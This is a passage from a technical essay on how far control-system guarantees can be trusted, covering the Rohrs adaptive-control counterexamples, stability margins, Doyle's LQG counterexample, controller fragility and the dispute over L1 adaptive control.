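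Rohrs and colleagues answered part of this in their paper. The reference input in their first simulation, a constant plus a sine wave, meets the usual definition of sufficient excitation, yet it destabilised the loop. Excitation therefore has to be at low frequencies and strong enough to outweigh the disturbances. Even then, they warned, the loop might tolerate only a very small modelling error. Åström had also insisted that the excitation be at the right frequencies, so by 1985 the two sides agreed about most of the mechanism but still disagreed about whether to blame the learning rule or the data that engineers feed it.

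In his review of the field's failures, Anderson objected to inferring instability from infinite gain. A small enough gain around a loop guarantees stability, but a loop can be stable without it, so infinite gain does not prove instability. An integrator, for example, has infinite gain because a constant input makes its output grow forever, yet many dependable industrial controllers contain one. Rohrs and colleagues proved that the gain was infinite, but they described their argument from there to instability as "somewhat heuristic" and relied on simulations to support it.

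Anderson's other objection was that working applications of adaptive control existed. Dumont and Huzmezan, in *Concepts, Methods and Techniques in Adaptive Control*, later described adaptive controllers as readily available to industries from process plants to aerospace, though still harder to use than standard controllers. This evidence counts against the claim that adaptive control is impractical, but it supports the published algorithms less, because a product that stops learning when the data are poor is a different system from the one in the theorem.

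Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) replied to the first simulation in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. They proved that if the algorithm never lets k_y fall below -16.7, all signals in the Rohrs example stay bounded for any bounded reference input. Without this limit, the simulation became unstable again. A designer has to know something about the dynamics that the model leaves out to place the limit on the safe side of -17.03. The theorem also assumes no disturbance, so it does not cover the last three rows of the table. Its bound on the error is also loose. With the simulation settings, the proof's formula gives a bound above a billion, but the simulated error stayed below 1 with the reference 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t.

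Most of the field accepted the main point of the criticism. Annaswamy and Fradkov write that the early gradient rules and the rules built on Lyapunov functions proved inadequate against bounded disturbances and unmodelled dynamics. They list more than a dozen papers from the following decade that tried to fix these rules.

### Testing a refutation

Like a guarantee, a refutation is a result about a model. It shows that the model fails, and that failure applies to a real machine only under certain assumptions. Readers can therefore ask critics for the same details that they would ask of anyone offering a guarantee.

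One failure refutes a claim about every plant, so the Rohrs simulations refute the claim that these controllers are stable on every plant that behaves like 2/(s + 1) at low frequencies. The simulations cannot show that the controllers fail on most plants. A phrase like "with high probability" requires a distribution of plants and disturbances, and neither the 1983 report nor the 1985 paper gives one.

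Next, the reader should separate what the critics proved from what they simulated or inferred, and check the sizes and durations in the simulations. Independent repetition helps a lot here, as the corrections of 1983 show. A rough hand calculation may be enough to catch a millionfold error.

It also matters which system failed. If the critics tested an algorithm exactly as published and the defenders point to a product with extra protection, both can be right. It then helps to ask which protection made the difference and whether the product's safety claim includes it.

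### Assumptions that nobody writes down

The theorems stated the condition on relative degree, so Rohrs could find it. Many other conditions are harder to find because no one has stated them. The survey by Li and colleagues gives some idea of which kinds papers leave out. It covers 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, of which 43 are on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance, which means checking a system while it operates.

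Li and colleagues labelled each of the 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees by type. Some items had more than one label, so percentages are shares of the 637 assumption labels or the 496 guarantee labels. Safety was the most common guarantee, at 27 per cent, followed by feasibility (a valid plan or control action exists) at 19, performance at 18, reliability at 16 and robustness at 11. The rest concerned resilience, stability, timing and security.

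Modelling accounted for 53.8 per cent of the assumption labels. Most of these concerned the form of the mathematical model, and a smaller group concerned how well the model fits the plant. External conditions, such as other vehicles, faults or the accuracy of a map, accounted for 19.0 per cent. Physical conditions, including actuator limits, timing and starting states, accounted for 18.7 per cent.

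Only 8.5 per cent of the assumptions concerned sensing or perception. Perception means software that interprets sensor data, for instance by finding pedestrians in a camera image. Perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind feasibility or performance guarantees, although missing a pedestrian is a safety problem. Assumptions specific to neural networks made up about 4 per cent, calculated by subtracting the other modelling labels from the total. Most papers with a neural network treated it as an ordinary mathematical function and said little about the network itself.

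These percentages measure what researchers wrote, which may differ from what their proofs needed. Li and colleagues warn that their broad label for the form of the model may have included assumptions about sensing or networks, that their choice of papers probably favoured modelling, and that page limits may explain some omissions. A second coder checked only 10 to 20 per cent of the labels. The percentages could therefore differ in another survey. But a controller that steers by camera depends on what the camera software detects, whether or not the paper mentions it.

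A reader can find many missing assumptions by following a signal around the control loop. The first question is how late, noisy or incomplete a sensor measurement may be. Similar questions apply to the software that interprets the measurement, the computer that must finish on time, and the actuator that carries out the command. The last question is what else acts on the plant. If the paper doesn't address one of these components, the proof probably treats it as perfect.

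Such conditions can be written precisely. Li and colleagues point to work by Yang and Ozay on controllers that lose some of their measurements. One condition of this kind is that at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing, which anyone with the sensor's log can check. For neural networks, Li and colleagues ask researchers to report at least a few numbers, such as a limit on how fast the output can change with the input, the calibration error, or the range of conditions in which the network is meant to work. They also ask whether a guarantee depends on the starting state, because many safety results in their sample hold only from a declared set of states.

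### The assumption ledger

The reader can keep a table with one row for each assumption, recording whether the theorem states it, whether anyone can test it, who or what would notice a violation during operation, and what would happen then. Here is the table for the simulated Rohrs loop.

| Assumption | Stated? | Testable? | Who monitors it? | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The relative degree is 1 | Yes | Yes. A sweep of test frequencies shows a lag beyond 90 degrees | Nobody | Near 16.1 radians per second, learning reinforces the error |
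| The plant's degree has a known upper limit | Yes | Only up to the highest frequency tested | Nobody | The loop has a stability limit, k_y = -17.03, that the model does not contain |
| Some fixed setting matches the reference model exactly | Yes, as a consequence of the conditions above | Yes, by comparing responses at several frequencies | Nobody | Some error remains. It was harmless at 8 radians per second and destructive at 16.1 |
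| The designer knows which way a command pushes the output | Yes | Yes, with one test command | The engineer who installs the controller | Each correction increases the deviation |
| Nothing disturbs the measured output | Yes, by setting the disturbance to zero | Yes, by holding the command still and watching the sensor | Nobody | k_y drifts. Under a constant 3.0, it reaches the limit in about 800 seconds |
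| The reference varies enough at low frequencies | Only for parameter convergence, and without the words "at low frequencies" | Yes, from a recording of the reference | Nobody | The parameters can wander along the line k_y + k_r = 0.5 |
| The actuator can deliver any command | No | Yes, from its data sheet | Nobody | Rohrs and colleagues did not simulate this |

The third row relates to a difficulty that Anderson and Gevers consider fundamental, which is that a designer who does not know the plant cannot tell whether the control objective is practical. Here it was not practical, because no constant values of k_y and k_r make a plant of relative degree 3 behave exactly like 3/(s + 3).

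The fourth column explains much of the disagreement between Rohrs and the practitioners. The simulated loop consisted of a plant and a learning rule, with nothing to detect a failing assumption. Åström's monitor would fill the sixth row. The backup controller that Rohrs and colleagues recommended also needs a monitor, because something has to trigger the switch.

Some rows contain assumptions that are false from the start, so monitoring cannot help. No deployed plant has exactly the relative degree of its model, a known limit on its degree or an output free of disturbances. A theorem that requires these properties does not apply directly to any machine, and a designer who wants a usable guarantee has to replace them with conditions that can hold.

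One way is to allow the model to be wrong by a limited amount. In *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026), the plant may depart from its model at each step by an amount η, as long as

|η| ≤ δ(1 + size of past outputs + size of past commands)

The theorem holds for every δ up to some threshold δ₀. If the model is a neural network, η can include the network's error in approximating the plant. A larger network may reduce that error but may also lower δ₀, and the paper leaves the relation between them to future research. In the ledger, this assumption is stated and could be true of a real machine, but an engineer would still need a number for δ₀ to test it.

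## Measure how far an assumption can fail before the guarantee does

No machine matches its model exactly, so an engineer needs to know how much mismatch is possible before a guarantee fails. Two control loops may both be stable on paper, even though one tolerates a 50 per cent error in the motor's strength and the other only 1 per cent. This tolerance, called the margin, is how far a stated quantity can depart from its assumed value while the guarantee still holds.

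### Gain, phase and delay margins

The scalar plant from earlier, with a = 1 and a fixed gain of 2, has x' = x + u and u = -2x. If the motor delivers m times the force the controller commands, then x' = (1 - 2m)x, and the deviation decays to zero whenever m is above 0.5. The gain margin is the range of m that keeps the loop stable, here from 0.5 to infinity.

Now let the motor deliver the right force, but τ time units late. As τ increases, the loop reaches a point where it oscillates steadily at some frequency ω. Substituting a steady oscillation into the equation gives

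2 cos ωτ = 1 and 2 sin ωτ = ω

so ωτ is 60 degrees and ω is √3. The phase margin is this extra lag of 60 degrees. The delay margin is the delay that causes it, which is 60 degrees in radians divided by ω, or about 0.60 time units.

Optimal state feedback guarantees the same gain and phase margins. In this method, also called the linear quadratic regulator or LQR, the controller sees every state variable of the plant. The designer chooses the feedback that minimises a running total of squared deviations and squared commands. For the scalar plant, minimising the total of qx² + u² gives the gain

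k = a + √(a² + q)

which is at least 2a when a is positive. Repeating the calculation with this k shows that the loop is stable for every m above a/k, and that the phase margin is the angle whose cosine is a/k. So the motor can deliver any force above half the assumed one, or the loop can take up to 60 degrees of extra lag.

These figures hold for linear plants with any number of state variables. Let L be the complex number that describes the loop's response to a sine wave after one trip around. Optimality implies that |1 + L| is at least 1 at every frequency, which keeps L well away from -1, the value at which an oscillation sustains itself. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, state the guarantee on the condition that the cost has no term multiplying a state variable by a command. Postlethwaite (2000), in *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers*, adds that a controller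 that samples its measurements only approaches these margins as the sampling rate increases.

Aircraft designers still rely on the result. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) uses it to guarantee the margins at the aircraft's control inputs for every design point. Margins at the sensors can differ, so a claimed margin needs to specify where it applies. In the same design, a component that estimates disturbances puts an upper limit of 32 decibels, a factor of about 40, on the gain of the yaw-rate measurement.

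A guaranteed phase margin does not imply a guaranteed delay margin either. With a = 1 and k = 100, the scalar loop has a phase margin of about 89 degrees, but a delay of only 0.016 time units destabilises it because its critical oscillation is so fast.

### Doyle's counterexample

Most machines have sensors for only some of their state variables, so an estimator has to infer the rest. This is usually a Kalman filter, which runs a model of the plant alongside the real one and corrects the model's state with each measurement. For a linear plant with Gaussian noise of known intensity, the filter has the smallest possible mean squared error. Feeding its estimates into optimal state feedback gives the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controller. The combined controller is also optimal, and the loop is stable if the model is exact.

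In the 1970s it was still an open question whether such a loop had any guaranteed margins. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, answered it with a counterexample and a three-word abstract: "There are none." His plant has two state variables:

x₁' = x₁ + x₂ + w

x₂' = x₂ + mu + w

y = x₁ + v

Here w is noise of intensity σ, v is sensor noise of intensity 1, and m is the true gain, which the designer takes to be 1. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². Writing z₁ and z₂ for the estimates, the optimal controller is

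u = -f(z₁ + z₂), with f = 2 + √(4 + q)

z₁' = z₁ + z₂ + d(y - z₁)

z₂' = z₂ + u + d(y - z₁), with d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

The behaviour of the whole loop depends on a polynomial of degree four, which *no gain margins lqg* (2017) works out in full:

s⁴ + (d + f - 4)s³ + (df - 2d - 2f + 6)s² + (d + f - 4 + 2(m - 1)df)s + 1 + (1 - m)df

Only the last two coefficients contain m. With q and σ both equal to 60, f and d are both 10, and the polynomial becomes

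s⁴ + 16s³ + 66s² + (200m - 184)s + (101 - 100m)

The stability test then takes three steps.

1. At m = 1 the polynomial equals (s² + 8s + 1)², whose roots are all negative. The loop is stable, as the theory says.
2. For stability, every coefficient must be positive. The last one requires m to be below 1.01, and the one before it requires m to be above 0.92.
3. The Routh–Hurwitz criterion has one further condition for a polynomial of degree four. Here it is 16 · 66 · (200m - 184) > (200m - 184)² + 16²(101 - 100m), which raises the lower limit to about 0.93.

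So the loop is stable only for m between about 0.93 and 1.01. If the motor is 2 per cent stronger than the designer thinks, the deviation doubles about every 16 time units. With the same feedback gain and exact knowledge of both state variables, the polynomial would be s² + (10m - 2)s + 1, and the loop would be stable for every m above 0.2.

The estimator causes the trouble because its model contains the assumed gain. Subtracting the estimator's equations from the plant's shows how the estimation error changes. If m is 1, the command cancels, and the error dies away whatever the controller does. Otherwise a term (m - 1)u remains, so commands create estimation errors, and those errors affect the next commands. The designer's model does not include this feedback loop.

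In this example, no choice of weights raises the upper limit on m above 1.0625, because the limit is at most 1 + 1/(df), and f and d are always above 4. The limit approaches 1 as q or σ grows, although Doyle remarks that control engineers' folklore treated such changes as a way to improve a design.

Doyle concluded that designers must check the margins of each LQG controller, not that every one has poor margins. He also suggested designing the filter for fictitious noise as a remedy. Suppose the designer of this loop keeps f = 10 but pretends that the noise enters only x₂, alongside the command, with an intensity of a million. The loop is then stable for m between about 0.27 and 3.14. The estimator is no longer optimal for the real noise, and its two correction gains rise from 10 each to about 47 and 1,046, so it passes much more sensor noise to the motor.

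A controller that learns by trial and error can have the same weakness. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Venkataraman and Seiler applied reinforcement learning, which adjusts a controller to increase a reward, to a sampled version of Doyle's problem. The exact optimum was stable for m between 0.980 and 1.0007. Their search, from 30,000 random starting points, found a controller that scored 8.3 per cent worse on the objective and was stable for m between 0.963 and 1.011. They calculated the rewards exactly from the model instead of estimating them from trials, so the experiment shows what successful learning leads to but is weaker evidence about learning from limited data.

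Venkataraman and Seiler increased the controller's margins by varying the motor's strength during training, multiplying each trial's commands by a random factor near 1. A wider range of factors gave larger margins but worse performance. Increasing the outside noise would not have helped, because in this example more noise makes the optimal controller's margins smaller.

### Small errors in the controller itself

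Robust control, the practice of designing a controller for a range of possible systems instead of a single model, grew partly out of such problems. In *Robust and optimal control*, Doyle (1996) says it is commonly viewed as a reaction to perceived inadequacies of optimal control. In *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997) argued that robust control overlooked a weakness. Using examples from the literature, they showed that controllers designed to be optimal or robust could become unstable after tiny changes to their own coefficients, and they called such controllers fragile.

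*Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Mäkilä, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998) contains the first exchange. Mäkilä objected that the problem was well known, that the examples were poor, and that engineers could fix the problem by changing the optimisation criterion or how they implemented the controller. Keel and Bhattacharyya rejected every objection.

Their first example supports the objection about the criterion. The plant is (s - 1)/(s² - s - 2), and the aim was to make the upper gain margin as large as possible. The resulting controller tolerated a 3.5-fold increase in gain, but a decrease of less than 0.1 per cent made the loop unstable. A simpler family of controllers, c(s + 1)/(s - b), shows how this can happen. With a gain error m, the loop's polynomial is

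s² + (mc - b - 2)s + (2b - mc)

so the loop is stable when mc lies between b + 2 and 2b. With b = 7 and c = 12, m can be anything from 0.75 to 1.17. Reducing c to 9.1 raises the upper limit to 1.54, but it also raises the lower limit to 0.99. A designer who looks only at the upper limit would call this an improvement. In practice, the gain could fall by 1 per cent because the motor is weak or because somebody rounds c down to 9, and either would destabilise the loop.

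Moreira and Basilio (2007), in *Fragility problem revisited*, recalculated the examples. They report that Mäkilä (1999), in *Fragility and robustness puzzles*, had found an error in the first controller. The corrected controller was still fragile and tolerated changes of only 0.14 per cent in its coefficients, less than rounding to three significant figures can cause. When Moreira and Basilio balanced the upper and lower gain margins instead, their controller tolerated changes of 14.2 per cent.

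They also found that the measure of fragility could be badly misleading. For a magnetic suspension controller, Keel and Bhattacharyya had calculated a tolerance of 1.45 × 10⁻¹³ per cent, not far above the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. That figure is the size of the smallest change that destabilises the loop, about 1,180, divided by the length of the vector of all the controller's coefficients. The coefficients range in size from about 1,500 to 8 × 10¹⁷, so the largest ones dominate that length. But nearly all of the destabilising change is in a coefficient of 1,468, which changes by 80 per cent. If every coefficient may change by the same percentage at once, the loop tolerates 6.58 per cent.

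The examples show that optimisation can produce a fragile controller, but not that it usually does. Moreira and Basilio trace the fragility in the ones they redesigned to the choice of criterion or weights. Paattilammi and Makila (1999) reached a similar view in *Fragility and robustness*, a case study of paper-machine control. Keel and Bhattacharyya had themselves noted that fragility usually shows up as very poor gain and phase margins, so a designer who checks those margins in both directions would normally catch it. The dispute also shows that the controller's own coefficients belong on the list of assumptions. The arithmetic of any program that checks a proof, including a neural network verifier, belongs there too.

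### A delay margin for an adaptive controller

Calculating margins is harder for an adaptive controller because its gains keep changing. Hussain, Yildiz and colleagues (2017), in *Computable Delay Margins for Adaptive Systems With State Variables Accessible*, nevertheless derived a delay margin that a designer can calculate before switching the machine on. (Proponents of another design, L1 adaptive control, have also claimed guaranteed delay margins.) In their plant, the command arrives τ seconds late:

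x' = Ax + bu(t - τ)

The designer knows b and a range for the unknown entries of A. The controller measures every state variable, and projection keeps its parameters within a box. The theorem guarantees a positive delay τ* such that all signals stay bounded for every delay up to τ*, whatever the plant's starting state.

In the proof, a large error makes learning drive one key parameter quickly to the edge of its box. The designer has set that edge so that, if the delay is short, the feedback there is strong enough to stabilise every plant in the range. The error therefore cannot grow without limit while the parameter stays at the edge. If the parameter later leaves the edge, the key component of the error must be small by then, and the argument starts again.

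The formula for τ* takes the smaller of two quantities. In a worked example with two state variables, they are

4.8/r² seconds and 0.00478 seconds

where r is the size of the reference input. For r up to 31 the guaranteed margin is 4.78 milliseconds. For r = 100 it would be 0.48 milliseconds. The formula also shows how the designer's choices affect the margin: faster learning reduces the first quantity, and a larger box generally reduces the second.

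The proof guarantees safety in the model for every delay up to 4.78 milliseconds, a margin Hussain and colleagues call "quite conservative". In simulations the signals became unbounded when the delay exceeded 245 milliseconds, about fifty times that margin, so no guarantee for this example can extend much beyond that delay. Delays in between may be safe, but nobody has proved it. This gap matters in practice because a computer that updates its command 100 times a second holds each one for 10 milliseconds, which is longer than the proven margin.

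The theorem also proves only boundedness, so the size of the bound still matters. With the simulation's settings and r = 30, the proof's formula gives a bound of at least 28,000 on the key component of the error, which started at 82.

A margin is most useful when the designer can calculate it without knowing the true plant. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that an LQG controller designed from an estimated model keeps the loop stable if the estimation errors are below a certain limit. It contrasts this with Doyle's result that no margin holds for all LQG problems. But the limit depends on the true plant and its optimal controller, which the designer doesn't have.

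A safety claim should state a margin for each assumption that is likely to fail. Hussain and colleagues do this for delay, but a full list of the worked example's assumptions includes several with no stated margin.

| Assumption | Margin |
|---|---|
| The command arrives without delay | 4.78 milliseconds proved, for r up to 31. Failure beyond 245 in simulation |
| The plant's natural frequency and damping lie in a known range | Covered throughout the range, with no figure for plants outside it |
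| The designer knows b exactly | None given, though Hussain and colleagues expect the result to extend to an unknown scale factor |
| Nothing disturbs the plant | None given |
| The controller measures every state variable exactly | None given |

A margin measured for one assumption may not hold when two fail at once. A motor that responds both weakly and late can destabilise a control loop that would tolerate either fault alone. Engineers therefore also use the disk margin, which covers simultaneous errors in gain and phase.

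### Guarantees of parts

The last row of the table gives the assumption that failed in Doyle's example. Optimal state feedback has its margins only if the controller receives the true state, and an estimator supplies only an estimate. If the model is exact, a stable estimator and stable feedback make a stable loop, but the margins don't carry over, so somebody has to calculate them for the complete loop.

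A similar problem arises with AI agents. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents that cannot reach a forbidden outcome alone can reach it together if the outcome requires two capabilities and each agent has one. For example, one agent might be able to read medical records and the other to publish web pages. Spera acknowledges that the mathematical point is not new. Of 900 recorded sequences of tool use, 42.6 per cent included a step that required several capabilities at once. This figure measures how common such dependencies are, but not how often they lead to harm.

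Robotics researchers face Doyle's version of the problem in safety filters, programs that change a proposed command as little as possible to keep a machine within safe limits. Most such filters assume perfect knowledge of the state, which is rarely available, according to *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026). *ATOM-CBF* (2025) warns that acting on a neural network's estimate without allowing for its error can violate the safety constraint. If a filter keeps a robot an estimated 1 metre from a wall, and the estimate can be 0.3 metres too large, the true distance may be only 0.7 metres.

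If the error has a known limit, the designer can restore the guarantee by making the filter keep an estimated distance of 1.3 metres. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) develops conditions of this kind for more general systems. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) treats the estimator and the controller together and proves that the true state stays inside the safe set if the estimate stays inside a suitably smaller one.

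The extra 0.3 metres protects the robot only if the estimate stays that accurate while the filter is steering. An accuracy figure measured with the filter off may not apply, because the filter's commands can cause estimation errors, as the controller's commands did in Doyle's loop when the motor was stronger than modelled.

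## Find what the guarantee cost and what earns the credit

Designers can often increase a margin, but usually with a trade-off. After the Rohrs simulations, researchers changed the learning rules of adaptive controllers so that the parameters could no longer drift without limit. Each change reduced accuracy or speed, or required more knowledge about the plant. A reader needs to know the trade-off and which part of the system produces the guaranteed behaviour. A learning controller may pass a test because it learns, or because its designer added an ordinary filter.

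### What the repairs gave up

Dead zones, projection, leakage (also called σ-modification) and normalisation became standard repairs in the 1980s. Engineers also use the first three against bursting. Normalisation divides each update by a measure of signal size.

The scalar controller shows how much leakage can cost. Its plant is x' = ax + u, its command is u = -kx, and with a leak of rate σ its learning rule becomes

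k' = x² - σk

The gain now falls whenever x² is below σk, so a small lasting disturbance can no longer raise it forever. But the loop comes to rest only when x' and k' are both zero. Apart from the unstable resting point at x = 0 and k = 0, this requires k = a and

x = √(σa)

With a = 4, σ = 0.01 and no disturbance, the deviation settles at 0.2. Without the leak, it would go to zero.

The deviation also swings widely before it settles at 0.2. From a deviation of 1 and a gain of 0, the gain first rises to about 8.1 and the deviation falls almost to zero. The gain then leaks away and drops below 4 after about 70 time units, which makes the loop unstable. The deviation grows in a burst that peaks at 2.4 after about 165 time units, more than twice its starting value. Later bursts are smaller. In a real machine, noise would set off the first burst sooner and keep it smaller, because the gain would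 have had less time to fall.

The required leak rate depends on the dynamics that the model leaves out, which the designer may not know. In *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues (2011) added leakage to the controller in Rohrs's example and applied the reference input that had destabilised it. With a leak rate of 0.2 the parameters settled, but with 0.1 they drifted until the loop failed.

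A variant called e-modification multiplies the leak by the size of the error, so the leak vanishes when the error reaches zero. In the scalar example with the same numbers, the deviation goes to zero and the gain stays near 8. The flight tests described below show that this variant also has a drawback.

Normalisation protects the loop by limiting how fast large signals can move the parameters. For the scalar controller, one version is

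k' = x²/(1 + x²)

so the gain can rise by at most 1 per time unit, however large the deviation. With a = 4 and a starting deviation of 1, the peak deviation rises from 4.1 to about 4,200. Both loops satisfy the same theorem, that x tends to zero and k stays bounded.

Researchers also disagreed about what normalisation achieved. Khargonekar and Ortega argued in 1989 that the proofs in four papers did not establish a robustness margin that stays above zero. Ioannou defended the results as correct in *Reply to 'Comments on the robust stability analysis of adaptive controllers'* (1990). Two decades later, Ioannou and Ortega were on the same side of a larger dispute.

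### L1 adaptive control

Faster learning reduces the tracking error of a standard adaptive controller but makes the loop less tolerant of delay. Hovakimyan and colleagues show this for a plant x' = -x + u + d, where d is an unknown disturbance. If the controller estimates only d, the standard design becomes an ordinary integrator with the learning rate as its gain. At a learning rate of 1,000, the loop's phase margin is 1.8 degrees, and a delay of a thousandth of a time unit destabilises it.

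Cao and Hovakimyan proposed L1 adaptive control in 2006 to avoid this trade-off. *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control*, from Hovakimyan's research group, describes the method's main contribution as separating adaptation from robustness. A designer could then make learning as fast as the computer allows and still have a guaranteed delay margin and predictable transients. The intended application was aircraft certification, where engineers must now calculate margins for every operating point.

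To see the design at work, take the unstable plant x' = 5x + u and suppose that the designer wants it to behave like x' = -x. The plant can also be written as

x' = -x + u + θx

where θ is 6, but the designer knows only that it lies between -6 and 6. The L1 controller has three parts.

1. A state predictor runs a copy of the plant with an estimate h in place of θ. Its state p follows p' = -p + u + hx.
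2. A learning rule corrects the estimate from the prediction error ε = p - x. The rule is h' = -gxε, with a very large learning rate g.
3. A low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through and weakens fast ones, smooths the command. A standard adaptive controller would apply u = -hx directly. The L1 controller uses u' = -k(u + hx), where k is the filter's bandwidth, roughly the highest frequency that it passes.

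The Lyapunov function ε² + (h - θ)²/g never increases. So if the predictor starts exactly at the plant's state, the prediction error can never exceed the initial error in h divided by √g, which is why the high learning rate helps. With h starting at 0 and g = 10,000, the limit is 0.06. This limit holds from the start for any command, whereas the earlier theorems guarantee only what happens eventually.

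The command needs a further argument, since p and x could grow together. Hovakimyan and colleagues compare the loop with a reference system in which the controller knows θ but still has the filter. They prove that the two systems stay within a distance proportional to 1/√g, provided the reference system satisfies a stability condition based on the L1-norm, the largest possible ratio of a system's peak output to its peak input.

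### The fixed controller inside

*Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1–“Adaptive” Control* (Ortega and Panteley, 2014) starts from the premise of adaptive control that a suitable controller exists, but its parameters are unknown and have to be estimated from measurements. If someone could build the same controller without the unknown parameters, they would not need to estimate them. *L1–“Adaptive” Control Always Converges to a Linear PI Control*, also by Ortega and Panteley, proves that this is true of the basic L1 design, in which every state variable is measured and the way commands enter the plant is known.

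The scalar example needs only three lines of algebra. Split the estimate into its true value and its error:

u' = -k(u + θx) - k(h - θ)x

By the plant's own equation, u + θx equals x' + x. Substituting gives

u' = -k(x' + x) - k(h - θ)x

and θ has disappeared from the first part. Integrating that part gives a command of -kx minus k times the running total of x. This is a proportional-integral (PI) controller, the most common kind in industry, with both of its gains fixed at k. The remaining part, k(h - θ)x, acts as a disturbance on it. The algebra holds for any way of choosing h, even at random.

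Any adaptive controller equals a fixed controller plus a term for the estimation error. But the fixed part usually contains the unknown parameter, so nobody can build it. In a standard adaptive controller here, the fixed part would be -θx, which requires knowing that θ is 6. With the filter, the fixed part can be built without knowing θ, because the controller can infer the combined effect of u and θx from the motion of x.

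Ortega and Panteley then prove that if all signals stay bounded, (h - θ)x tends to zero, so the L1 controller converges to the PI controller. A high learning rate brings it close sooner. Since (h - θ)x equals ε' + ε, the L1 controller is exactly the PI controller with the prediction p in place of the measurement x. In the example, p and x differ by at most 0.06. The proponents' performance bound therefore also limits how much the L1 controller can differ from a controller that does not learn.

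Without the extra term, the behaviour of the loop depends on the polynomial

s² + (k - 5)s + k

and the loop is stable for every k above 5.

Ortega and Panteley make two statements that go further than their proofs. They claim that there is a threshold for k above which the PI controller is stable for all unknown parameters. No single threshold works for every plant, because a plant with 50 in place of 5 needs k above 50. Their argument does show that each plant has its own threshold, but a designer still needs a bound on the unknown parameter to choose k, just as an L1 designer does.

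They also claim that the L1 controller cannot stabilise a plant if the PI controller fails to. In their proof, they treat (h - θ)x as an external input that decays to zero, and infer that a linear system whose signals stay bounded under this input must be stable without it. But the input depends on the state. The adaptive controller with k' = x² is a counterexample. Its command decays to zero and its signals stay bounded from every starting point, although the plant x' = ax is unstable without the command.

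In the scalar case, the conclusion still holds by a different argument. If the estimate settles at a value h, the polynomial near x = 0 is s² + (k - 5)s + k(h - 5). When k is below 5, at least one root has a positive real part whatever h is, so no value of the estimate can stabilise the loop. For plants with several state variables, other estimates might stabilise a loop that the PI controller does not, and the published proof does not rule this out.

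### The price of the filter

The L1-norm condition requires more bandwidth than the PI controller needs for stability. For the example, the condition is that 6 times the L1-norm of

s/((s + 1)(s + k))

is less than 1. The norm works out at 2/k^(k/(k - 1)), so k must exceed about 9.15, whereas the PI loop is stable above 5. The stricter condition does buy something. In the proponents' theorem it also covers a θ that varies with time between -6 and 6, which the polynomial above does not.

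*Comments on L1-adaptive control* (Ortega and Panteley, 2014) reports that the published stability condition cannot be verified even in basic examples. In this example, a designer who knows the limit of 6 can verify the condition with a calculator, so the objection does not apply to every basic example.

The guaranteed delay margin also comes from the fixed controller. Hovakimyan and colleagues define it as the margin of a linear system, and for the scalar example that system has the loop function

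k(s + 1)/(s(s - 5))

This is exactly the loop function of the PI controller. An engineer could calculate the guaranteed margin with textbook methods, without mentioning adaptation. The theorem states that for every delay below that margin, some learning rate and projection limit keep the L1 loop stable. The required projection limit depends on how far from zero the plant may start. In *Stability Margins of L1 Adaptive Controller*, Cao and Hovakimyan similarly described their result as a conservative lower bound calculated from an equivalent linear system.

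The next table gives the margin for several bandwidths, and the lasting difference between the output and the desired response when the reference is a sine wave of amplitude 1 and frequency 1. The figures are exact for the PI controller, and the L1 controller's figures approach them as the learning rate grows.

| Bandwidth k | L1-norm condition | Delay margin, in time units | Lasting error |
|---|---|---|---|
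| 6 | Not met | 0.101 | 0.71 |
| 10 | Met | 0.107 | 0.35 |
| 20 | Met | 0.065 | 0.15 |
| 100 | Met | 0.015 | 0.03 |

A standard adaptive controller would bring the last column to zero in the ideal case. The L1 designer gives that up and can reduce the error only by making the system less tolerant of delay. Hovakimyan and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and present it as realistic, because no controller can correct errors at frequencies where the plant hardly responds. In their account, the filter sets the balance between performance and robustness, so adaptation has not removed the trade-off.

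The filter can also reduce the gain margin. In the proponents' example with an unknown disturbance, the standard controller tolerates any increase in the plant's gain. The L1 controller's phase margin approaches 90 degrees as learning gets faster, but its gain margin approaches a factor of 2. The simpler loop that describes the limit of infinitely fast learning has an infinite gain margin, so, as Hovakimyan and colleagues point out, engineers cannot use it to calculate the L1 controller's gain margin.

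Another objection is that the limit of 0.06 on the prediction error holds only if the predictor starts exactly where the plant does. If the measured starting value is wrong by 0.5, the limit becomes 0.504, and no learning rate can reduce it below 0.5. Hovakimyan and colleagues address this with a second theorem, which shows that for plants with constant parameters the effect of a wrong starting value dies away exponentially. That settles the long-run behaviour, but an engineer who has to keep a peak below some limit must still include the initial error.

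Ioannou, Annaswamy, Narendra and colleagues (2014), in *L1-Adaptive Control*, examined a simple plant with measured states and concluded that the filter worsens the bounds on performance and robustness compared with standard adaptive control. Several of them had a stake in the comparison, because Ioannou had co-invented σ-modification and Narendra and Annaswamy had invented e-modification. A worse bound also means only that less has been proved about a loop, and the loop may still behave better.

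Their other objection is that very high learning rates make the equations stiff, meaning that some quantities change much faster than others and a computer needs tiny time steps to follow them. *What is L1 adaptive control* (2013) goes further, arguing that the proponents mistook numerical oscillations for a property of adaptive control and added a filter to hide them. The proponents' linear example contradicts the strong form of this charge, because the standard loop's phase margin falls towards zero in the exact equations, without any numerical approximation. The same paper makes a better point, that proponents often compared their design with a standard controller at learning rates that robust adaptive control rules out.

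### The proponents' reply

Hovakimyan's group rejected the journal critiques as wrong and published a detailed rebuttal on its website. In the Q&A, the group agrees that L1 control is connected to PI control. For a linear plant with known parameters and an unknown disturbance, it says, an engineer can turn a PI controller into the L1 controller by both applying the integrator to the prediction error instead of the tracking error and adding a low-pass filter after it. The integrator's gain can then be as high as the processor permits, which lets the controller compensate for rapidly changing uncertainties.

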